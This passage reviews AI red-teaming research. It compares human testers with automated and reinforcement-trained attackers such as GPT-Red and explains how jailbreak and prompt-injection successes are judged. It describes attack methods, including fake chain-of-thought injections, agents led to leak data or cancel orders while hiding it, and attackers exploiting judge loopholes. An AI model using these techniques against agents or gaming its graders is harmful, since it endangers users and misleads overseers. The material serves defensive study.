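Better models may remove many of these errors, but some disagreements are about what counts as harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story in which pirates demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the story for violence, while HarmBench's classifier treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues wanted to count fake news only if it could plausibly do harm, but to count instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work. Someone has to make that choice before anyone can measure a judge's accuracy. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

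CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the human judgement needed to assess results at Generative Red Team 2, an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. Participants looked for ways one language model departed from its published description, and had to show that each failure was statistically likely to recur. Software helped them run the same prompt many times, but a team of judges spent the whole weekend assessing every report by hand, because what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective and uncertain. CSET concluded that organisations would probably still need experts in the subjects they test.

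In an example from *AutoRed*, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics for an infected dog, and a DeepSeek model suggests colloidal silver and manuka honey while advising the owner to consult a vet. A vet could say whether that answer is dangerous, but a general annotator might not assess it correctly, and nor might a judge model trained on that annotator's labels. Wan and colleagues found the same limit when they labelled replies. An annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

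Researchers often avoid the need for expertise by asking only whether the model tried to comply, as HarmBench and *A Coin Flip for Safety* do. With clear instructions, people can then agree closely. Two expert annotators in *Say It Differently* (2025) sorted replies into ethical and unethical and reached a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The study's model judges also did well on openly harmful replies but had blind spots, and one did somewhat worse than the other on persuasive misinformation. Judging only compliance makes verdicts more consistent, but someone with the relevant knowledge still has to work out how dangerous the replies are.

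### What a program can check

A program can judge many attacks on agents without a person interpreting the reply. If an attacker injects an instruction to send a confidential file to an outside address, a program can check the simulated outbox to see whether the agent sent it there. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks that Nasr and colleagues used, relies on this kind of check to determine whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, regardless of how the agent described its actions.

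Copied text is also easy to check. HarmBench detects copyrighted material with a program rather than a language model, because a model could confuse an imitation of a song with the song itself. The program breaks the reply into overlapping pieces, converts each into a short numerical fingerprint and compares the fingerprints with those of the original. This method tolerates small changes in wording, and the benchmark doesn't have to distribute the protected text.

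These checks remove the judge's opinion from the result, but they can still be wrong. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, AgentDojo sometimes gave the wrong verdict, and human judges settled the participants' appeals. The researchers also tested a filter that removes suspected injections. It misclassified some of the secrets the attacker was supposed to steal as injections and deleted them, so attempts to steal them could not succeed. The researchers noticed this and excluded the affected tasks from the filter's results. Otherwise, the check would have correctly recorded that no secret got out, and the filter would have looked more effective than it was.

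Engineers also have to decide what each check should require. Contest participants had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's. Requiring both makes sense if the victim would notice an unfinished task, but a stolen file is a loss whether or not the user's task is finished. A check also covers only the outcome its author anticipated. A program that checks only the outbox won't detect an agent publishing the same file on a public web page.

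## Do people still find failures that automated search misses?

People still find failures that automated searches miss, but few published studies compare one person with one program under equal conditions. Some compare a crowd with a single run of a search. Others let human testers hold a long conversation with the model, while the program sends only one message. These differences can determine whether people or programs appear to do better.

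### Expert testers against single-turn attacks

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that people were much more successful than automated attacks. Experienced testers attacked defended versions of Llama 3 8B, using 240 behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per behaviour, with no limit on the number of turns. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

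The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, on three of the defences. RR and LAT train the model by acting on its internal activity, while DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the combined column counts a behaviour if any of the six attacks elicited it.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
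|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |

People succeeded more often than the combined automated attacks, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to confirm each success, whether human or automated, so lenient judging doesn't explain the gap.

The testers' longer conversations probably also account for much of their lead. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, while all six programs had to succeed with a single message. The testers' single-turn successes covered only about 6% of behaviours, averaged over all the defences they attacked, which is less than the combined automated attacks achieved on any of the three defences in the table. The 6% understates what the testers could have done in one message, because nobody had asked them to limit themselves to one.

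The programs had other disadvantages. They ran with HarmBench's default settings, and nobody adapted them to the defences. The researchers also left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet public. But GCG and one other attack could use the model's weights, which the human testers never saw. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison, and add that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. Automated multi-turn attacks have since become common (Miah and colleagues tested seven in 2026), so the 2024 result shows the limits of single-turn methods more than those of automation.

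The testers also attacked CYGNET, a closed model whose developers had reported that no automated attacks using text input succeeded, while an attack that altered the numbers inside the model succeeded 7.9% of the time. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours against CYGNET and 51.7% against RR, although RR had looked weaker in automated tests. The automated figures for CYGNET come from a different setup, so the comparison is loose, but a developer who had ranked the two defences by automated tests alone would probably have picked the one that people found easier to break.

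The testers did worse when they lacked knowledge of the subject. In a separate experiment, they tried to recover biology knowledge that researchers had trained a model to forget. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, and they found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points on 43 questions, but their success rate was lower than on any of the HarmBench tests.

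### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison in October 2025 by running a contest and an evolutionary search on some of the same tasks. In 29 scenarios, contestants and the search both had to plant an instruction that would make an AI agent carry out an attacker's task. Each scenario paired a task with a particular model, usually protected by one of the published defences.

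In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one contest participant succeeded. The automated search succeeded in 20 (69%), within its limit of 800 queries per scenario. The organisers gave the models pseudonyms and didn't tell participants which ones had a defence.

The 100% is the combined result of up to 500 people working independently on a scenario, though, while the search had one run with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues describe people as using fewer queries, with the best participant needing as few as 50. But 400 people sending 50 queries each would send 20,000 in total, 25 times the search's limit.

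Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is uneven, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. It also uses the best of three people, chosen after the results were known, but not the best of three search runs.

In the same data, a crowd easily beat the automated search, the best individual beat it narrowly, and two other committed individuals lost to it. The crowd's result is relevant to a company deciding whether to hold an open contest, and the individual results to one deciding whether to hire another tester.

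### How repeated tries change the result

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and one failure doesn't affect the next try. The chance that all of k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The contest gives a realistic value for p. In one challenge, the target was GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. At one of the model's two reasoning settings, 0.2% of participants' submissions succeeded. With p = 0.002, the chance of at least one success would be 9.5% in 50 tries, 80% in 800 and 98% in 2,000, so a crowd can be almost certain to break a system even when nearly all its attempts fail.

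However, the success rate per submission is a poor measure of skill. Participants scored more points for shorter prompts, so they had a reason to keep submitting new versions of a prompt that already worked. Their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter can only block attacks, so the rise must reflect differences in who submitted prompts and how often.

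The formula also fails if some scenarios are much harder than others. The expected share of N scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once is then:

S(k) = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Suppose an automated attack is run on ten scenarios and its average success rate is 20% per try. If the rate is 20% in every scenario, 20 tries at each will break nearly all of them. If the attack always succeeds in two scenarios and never in the other eight, the average is the same, but any number of tries will break only two.

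Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models and sampled 49 replies to each under a range of settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the replies became more random. Many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working, and 49 tries were often enough to get a success.

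An experiment with AI agents shows that the simple formula can be far from the truth. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) used 70 challenges from Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking AI systems. An attacker solves a challenge by obtaining a secret string. Each agent received the same instructions as a human participant, wrote its own code and usually had ten runs at each challenge.

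The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. With ten runs per challenge, it solved 43 of the 70 challenges (61%), but it would have solved 99.8% if every run had had the same chance of success. It typically succeeded in seven or eight of its ten runs on the challenges it solved, and in none on the other 27. A Llama 4 model succeeded in only 1% of its runs but solved 10% of the challenges, because each of its seven successes was on a different challenge.

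A search's failures on hard scenarios tend to be correlated because they have the same causes. The search keeps using the same attacker model, the same instructions and the prompts that have scored best so far. If none of the strategies it tends to use works on a target, the next hundred prompts will probably fail for the same reason. This is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' search, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

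Restarting the search would help to some extent. If each fresh run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two runs would succeed in 90% of scenarios, and at least one of three in 97%. If the search always failed in the same nine scenarios, more runs would add nothing. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs.

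A crowd has an advantage here because its members don't all fail for the same reasons. Two attackers who each succeed in 70% of scenarios will together succeed in 70% if they fail in the same ones, but in 91% if their failures are independent. Adding a person with different ideas, or a different program, can therefore help more than running the same program again.

### When people choose to automate

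On Crucible itself, users who automated did better. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. These rates count each user's final result on each challenge, rather than individual attempts, of which only 1.97% succeeded.

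Automation was rare. It featured in 347 of about 6,630 pairings of a user with a challenge, or 5.2%. (The paper applies this figure to users in some places and to attacks in others, but it matches the share of pairings.)

The users chose whether to automate, so the gap doesn't measure how much automation would help everyone else. Those who wrote attack scripts probably knew more about security and were more determined than those who didn't. The median user made only 18 attempts across all challenges, so many of the unsuccessful manual attempts may have come from people who soon gave up.

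The way the researchers identified automation adds to the problem. They inferred it from users' activity, with help from a trained classifier and two language models, and did not ask users how they had worked. Their starting rules labelled a session of ten or fewer requests as manual and one of more than 1,000 as automated, so a script that succeeded within ten requests would initially have been labelled manual. A user who kept returning to a challenge also had more chances both to solve it and to have a session labelled as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably counted some manual sessions as automated.

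Differences between the challenges, at least, don't explain the gap. Users who automated had a higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some of those comparisons rest on very few people. On the challenge with the lowest success rate per attempt, which drew 55,201 attempts, about 6% of users who automated succeeded (a single person), compared with 4% of those who didn't.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and then use programs to explore variations, but their results don't directly support this. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. The mixed group may have had harder challenges, since someone whose script works at once has no reason to try anything else. Because users weren't randomly assigned to an approach, the data can't show which is better.

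The winner also changes if the measure is time. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. But people who can solve a challenge in two minutes don't write a program for it, so the manual figure includes many of the easiest cases. Dawson and colleagues report that AI agents were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. Such ratios may mislead, because Mulla and colleagues measured people's solve times on Crucible from the first attempt to the successful one, including any nights or weeks in between.

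The automated attacks also depended on people. Crucible provided sample code, but users had to turn it into an attack and decide what it should try. The 69.5% is mostly the success rate of people using programs they had written. Dawson and colleagues' agents come closer to replacing the person because they wrote their own code for each challenge, although engineers had built the agents' environment.

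### Experts and programs on 2026 models

In a more recent test, people and programs found different failures. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, hired seven experts to attack AI agents that handled simulated banking tasks. The experts worked for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model, or about $52 per successful strategy. A program then tried the successful strategies on every combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

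The researchers also ran two automated attacks. One used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write short additions to an existing injection. In the other, a language model wrote complete injections and revised them after reading the target's responses. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which at least one attack succeeded, first for the experts' strategies alone and then for all the attacks together. In the last two columns, a defence turned untrusted text into an image before the model read it.

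| Target | Experts, no defence | All attacks, no defence | Experts, with defence | All attacks, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6 | 83.3 | 21.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

The experts attempted 42 combinations. Zhang and colleagues give a total of 45 for the combined attacks, but the percentages for these four models only correspond to whole numbers out of 42. Using 42 as the total, the experts broke 20 combinations on the undefended GPT-5.4 mini, and the programs broke another 15. The seven experts therefore missed 15 of the 35 failures found in total.

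The automated attacks added nothing on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the comparison favoured the experts, who had worked on both models. The researchers ran no automated search against either and only reused attacks developed on other models. On Claude Haiku 4.5 without the defence, the experts had broken all but one combination, so the automated attacks could add almost nothing. GPT-5.4 mini is the only fair test of what they could add without the defence, and there they added a lot.

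These figures show what the programs added to the experts' results, but not how many failures the experts found that the programs missed. The totals also depend on how engineers set up the targets. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers used a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. With the default prompt, none of the reported attacks succeeded, often because the agent put off financial actions that the instructions hadn't fully specified.

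### What each side contributed

The clearest human contribution in these studies is the ability to change plan. Li and colleagues surveyed their testers, who described learning how each defence behaved and dropping methods that had stopped working. One had relied on a tactic against CYGNET, found it almost useless against LAT and worked out a replacement. Testers also noticed that some models became unusable after one refusal while others could recover, and they adjusted their conversations to suit. The programs in that study did not adapt in this way, as each kept to its own method throughout.

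People also made better use of context, because they could build on what a model had said several turns earlier. This advantage has shrunk now that automated attacks can run over several turns and read an agent's responses. The attacks in Zhang and colleagues' study could already read responses.

There is less evidence that people invent new strategies. Nasr and colleagues looked through their search's successful attacks and noticed no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. That is a limit of the search, but it doesn't prove that the contest participants did any better. One of Li and colleagues' testers described coming up with a tactic during the project that was new at least to that tester, though another language model wrote part of the material.

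Programs made more attempts than people and kept going longer. Mulla and colleagues describe an automated session that succeeded on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small variations that a person would probably have abandoned. They report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The 472.5 average can't apply to all 868 sessions they labelled as automated, because those sessions would then total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the data. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many.

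Running many tests also helps testers estimate how often a failure would recur, which is one reason *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends testing at scale. Sending the same prompt a thousand times by hand would be a poor use of an expert's time.

By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-Red, a trained attacker, substantially outperformed human attackers on a set of prompt-injection scenarios, but noted that people might still find scenarios or kinds of attack that it had not considered. The scenarios came from a human contest, so people had already chosen where to search. Organisers were still paying people to search for other failures later that year. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan held public prompt-injection contests in April, June, July and August, followed by a three-week bounty programme that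 several AI developers helped to fund.

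## Can a model trained to attack replace hand-built methods?

Engineers designed every step of GCG, PAIR and TAP, and none of these methods gets better with practice. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning can improve, because each success or failure changes the model. When Perez and colleagues tried this in 2022, their most aggressive attacker mostly produced variations of a single question. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained in 2026 on a far larger scale, found many kinds of attack and outperformed human testers on one set of tasks.

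### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

In reinforcement learning, the attacker model is called a policy, written π. Given a goal, it assigns a probability to every prompt it could write. Training tries to maximise the average reward:

J(π) = Σ π(x) R(x)

Here x is a prompt, π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes it, and R(x) is its reward, for instance 1 if the target misbehaves and 0 if it refuses. The program has the attacker write a batch of prompts, sends them to the target and scores the replies. It then compares each reward with the batch average, b:

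A(x) = R(x) − b

If one prompt in a batch of four succeeds, b is 0.25, so the successful prompt scores 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. The program adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Prompts similar to the successful one also become more likely, so the attacker can apply what it learned from one goal or target to the next. The program needs the target's replies but not its weights.

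Training an attacker to maximize its average success rate doesn't reward variety. Suppose one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and three others succeed 80% of the time. An attacker that uses all four equally averages 82.5%, while one that uses only the first averages 90%, so training pushes it towards the first. This narrowing reinforces itself, because an attacker that stops writing the other prompts no longer gets rewards for them. Developers end up with thousands of copies of one attack, when they need many different ones to find and fix a model's weaknesses.

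### Separating the goals from the attacks

According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI researchers Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split automated red-teaming into two steps. A language model first generates many different goals, and reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve them. The first step only requires varied goals, which ordinary language models can easily produce.

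For prompt injections, GPT-4 Turbo used a few examples to invent goals, such as making a reply urge the user to exercise daily. For jailbreaks, a model derived goals from an existing collection of harmful requests written by human red-teamers. Each goal came with its own test, such as whether the text urges daily exercise. A judge model answered yes or no, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the reward. Separate tests matter most for prompt injection, because no single classifier can recognise every failure.

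The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. The reward for each attempt is a product of four terms:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example rewards the first attempt for resembling a sample attack, which is different for every goal. R_diversity rewards later attempts for differing from earlier ones. The researchers added R_length, which penalises long prompts, because the attacker could raise its diversity score by padding prompts with arbitrary text.

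Multiplying the reward terms stops the attacker from neglecting one of them. Suppose one attack always works (1.0) but nearly repeats an earlier one (0.1), while another works less reliably (0.6) but is fairly new (0.5). Adding the terms would give both attacks a score of 1.1, but multiplying them gives the first attack 0.1 and the second 0.3.

The attacker tended to reuse the same tactics even when its goals varied, so Beutel and colleagues changed how they measured diversity. They represented each attack as a list of numbers, subtracted the part associated with its goal, and compared what remained, which mostly reflected style. The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks, and the trained attackers' figures are averages over three training runs.

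| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier method that rewards novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

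The full method, in the last row, had a success rate 17 points lower than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its style diversity was nearly ten times as high. On prompt injections, training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on the version. The attackers were trained on web pages and tested on function call results, so the skill carried over to a new setting.

The jailbreak success rates count any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, whether or not it matched the goal. Judged by each goal's own test, the attackers succeeded only 15% of the time with one attempt and 3% with several. They had learned to set off the moderation tool and largely ignored their instructions. Beutel and colleagues also found that results varied a lot between training runs and depended heavily on the design of the reward, so engineers had to tune the reward instead of the search.

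### Training the attacker and the defender together

An attacker that trains against a fixed target can exploit the same weakness indefinitely. In self-play, the target trains too. Whenever it learns to resist an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one 8-billion-parameter Llama model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to classify, and then, as the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

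The main rewards are zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. The defender gains by giving a harmless reply, and by refusing harmful requests but answering harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the intent of the original request.

The researchers proved a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's strategy D* satisfies:

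r(x, D*(x)) ≥ 0 for every prompt x

Here r is the judge's score for the reply, from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so at equilibrium its replies must average at least 0. If any prompt drew a reply that scored below 0, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. Every reply at equilibrium must therefore be safe, but only in the sense that the judge scores it as safe. The researchers acknowledge that real training may not reach an equilibrium.

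Training the attacker and defender together still helped in practice. It made the attacks 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. By the end, only about half of its rewritten requests kept their original intent.

The defender improved as well. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against the self-play model and 43.2% against one trained on a fixed list of attacks. But both models became worse at following instructions, scoring about 59% on one test, down from 74% before training. The experiments covered only single messages and mainly one family of models.

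The same model played both attacker and defender, so safety training for the defender also changed the attacker's weights, and the attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI kept the attacker separate from the defenders. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained against a range of models that included GPT-5.5 itself. Each round of training runs as follows:

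1. The program picks a defender and a task for it, such as researching a question on the web.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a harmful goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. Only its final version counts.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
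5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. The program updates both models.

These rewards are not zero-sum for most prompt injections hidden in outside material, because neither side is rewarded when the defender ignores the attack but fails at its task.

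OpenAI built the training scenarios largely by adapting tasks it already used to train its models, including web research, email, calendars and coding. Each scenario has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see and change. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not, for example, the user's standing instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and can query the defender a limited number of times. In some scenarios, it also receives a record of everything the defender did and the probabilities of the words the defender wrote, which few outside attackers could obtain.

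GPT-Red can also search more freely than the older methods, whose steps engineers fixed in advance. It can write programs to test many variations at once, combine strategies or narrow down a secret number step by step. In a separate test, OpenAI gave an untrained attacker model the same ability to query a defender and revise its attacks. The model succeeded more often this way than with the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased.

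In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the old problem of repetition returned. To counter this, OpenAI trained against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each.

The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI describes it as the largest documented training run devoted to language model safety.

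### The comparison with human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The contest had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or online shops in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in eight.

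Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to cause. They controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and the agent then had one turn to act. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model verified that the agent's final message gave the user no hint of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

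In OpenAI's replica, the target was GPT-5.1 and the scenarios differed from those GPT-Red was trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

The 13% figure can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant broke GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues' sample includes at most nine successful attacks on each model in each scenario, so its 109 attacks on GPT-5.1 must come from at least 13 scenarios. That is at least 35% of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and GPT-5.1 only took part in the second half. The figure also isn't the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was no higher than 8.5% for any model.

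The 13% is more likely an average over a selection of finished human attacks. OpenAI has such a collection, which it reruns on its models, and its paper compares average success rates. If so, the 84% is the success rate of an attacker that could test and revise its work in each scenario, while the 13% is how often a single finished human attack worked. GPT-Red may still have beaten the contestants as a group, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

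### What the attack training added

OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from, on the same scenarios. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as the human testers. Letting it test and revise its attacks raised its success rate considerably. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. Its lead over people therefore came only partly from training in how to attack, with the rest coming from a strong general model and the chance to practise on the target.

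The training made more difference on hard targets. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both models could carry lessons between scenarios and choose which to attack. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

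GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three objectives:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
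- cancel another customer's order

It achieved all three against the real agent. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, but the test covered only one system, and somebody had to supply a simulation that closely matched it.

### Why the result differs from earlier ones

Nine months before OpenAI published this result, Nasr and colleagues reported the opposite. Their contestants broke all 29 scenarios, while their automated search broke 69% of them. Several differences between the two studies could explain the opposite results.

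GPT-5.5 was a much stronger attacker than the older language model Nasr and colleagues used in their evolutionary search. It matched human attacks on its first try, before any training as an attacker.

The target, GPT-5.1, was also several versions behind the attacker. It seems to have been left out of GPT-Red's training, but GPT-Red had practised on later versions. Newer targets did better. On the same replica, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, was below 4%. That rate is averaged over attempts, while the 84% figure counts scenarios, so the two aren't directly comparable.

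The human results also measure different things. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 500 people succeeded, and OpenAI's 13% was almost certainly not calculated that way. In the arena, contestants divided their time among 13 models, and GPT-5.1 was added late and received fewer attempts than the others.

Finally, both studies gave attackers fixed scenarios with a specified harmful action, but only GPT-Red had trained extensively on such tasks. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check whether the action took place.

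Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red can discover strategies by itself. An early version found "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own. OpenAI says the technique was new when the model found it, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. Contestants in the arena were also using fake reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified. So a trained attacker independently found one of the best human strategies, but this doesn't show that it can find strategies people would miss.

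### How much safer GPT-Red made GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models more robust, and added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, the model failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

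The 0.05% figure doesn't cover instructions hidden in web pages or emails. It was also measured against the same attacker whose attacks OpenAI used in training, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a different one.

OpenAI also ran harder tests. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. These attacks are much stronger than a typical attempt, but a determined attacker would look for them.

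When OpenAI reran the contestants' old attacks on GPT-5.6, only one appeared to succeed, and a person who checked it found that the judge had scored it wrongly. A real attacker would adapt its attacks. GPT-Red did this and still succeeded less than 4% of the time on the arena replica. OpenAI built the attacker, the target and the replica, so an independent attacker would provide a stronger test.

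### What people still had to do

GPT-Red replaced most of the hand-written parts of an attack search, such as detailed attack instructions, the number of variations and the rules for choosing among them. Engineers designed the training instead. They turned ordinary tasks into attack scenarios, decided where an attacker could plausibly insert text, chose the harmful goals and wrote the rules for a valid attack. They also noticed when early attackers began to repeat themselves, and added more defenders to prevent it.

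OpenAI had to be especially careful in defining what counted as a successful attack. For jailbreaks, a judge scored each reply by how close it came to the most harmful possible answer. An attacker could have earned a high score by including harmful text in its own prompt and asking for a translation, which would give a real user nothing new. OpenAI therefore rejected such attacks, along with any that didn't resemble a plausible conversation.

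OpenAI reports that its attacker models still commonly exploited ambiguous rules. In one scenario, the instructions banned Unicode symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic check counted the Chinese characters as banned symbols, so the attack succeeded on a technicality. A better attacker may find more of these loopholes as well as more real weaknesses, and someone has to tell the two apart.

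OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will continue to cover the first two. OpenAI plans to extend the training to all three, so human testers may have less to do in these areas. Jailbreaks may prove the hardest to automate, because whether one succeeds depends on a judge's opinion, and reinforcement learning will reward the attacker for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

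## Which parts of red-teaming do AI companies still give to people?

Most of the public evidence on how AI companies divide red-teaming between people and AI comes from system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is one of the most detailed. OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help, so much of the testing concerned cyberattacks. GPT-Red and similar attacker models wrote many of the attacks. People still decided which risks to test for and helped judge how serious the results were.

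### Choosing the risks

OpenAI plans its tests around scenarios that describe who might misuse a model and where they would need its help. It has three scenarios for biological weapons, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It is developing four more for future models that might help experts create new threats. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists to work out which steps a model could make easier and how to test for them.

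People also set the scores at which a test result should cause concern. Three of Astra's biology tests were new and had no established threshold, so OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

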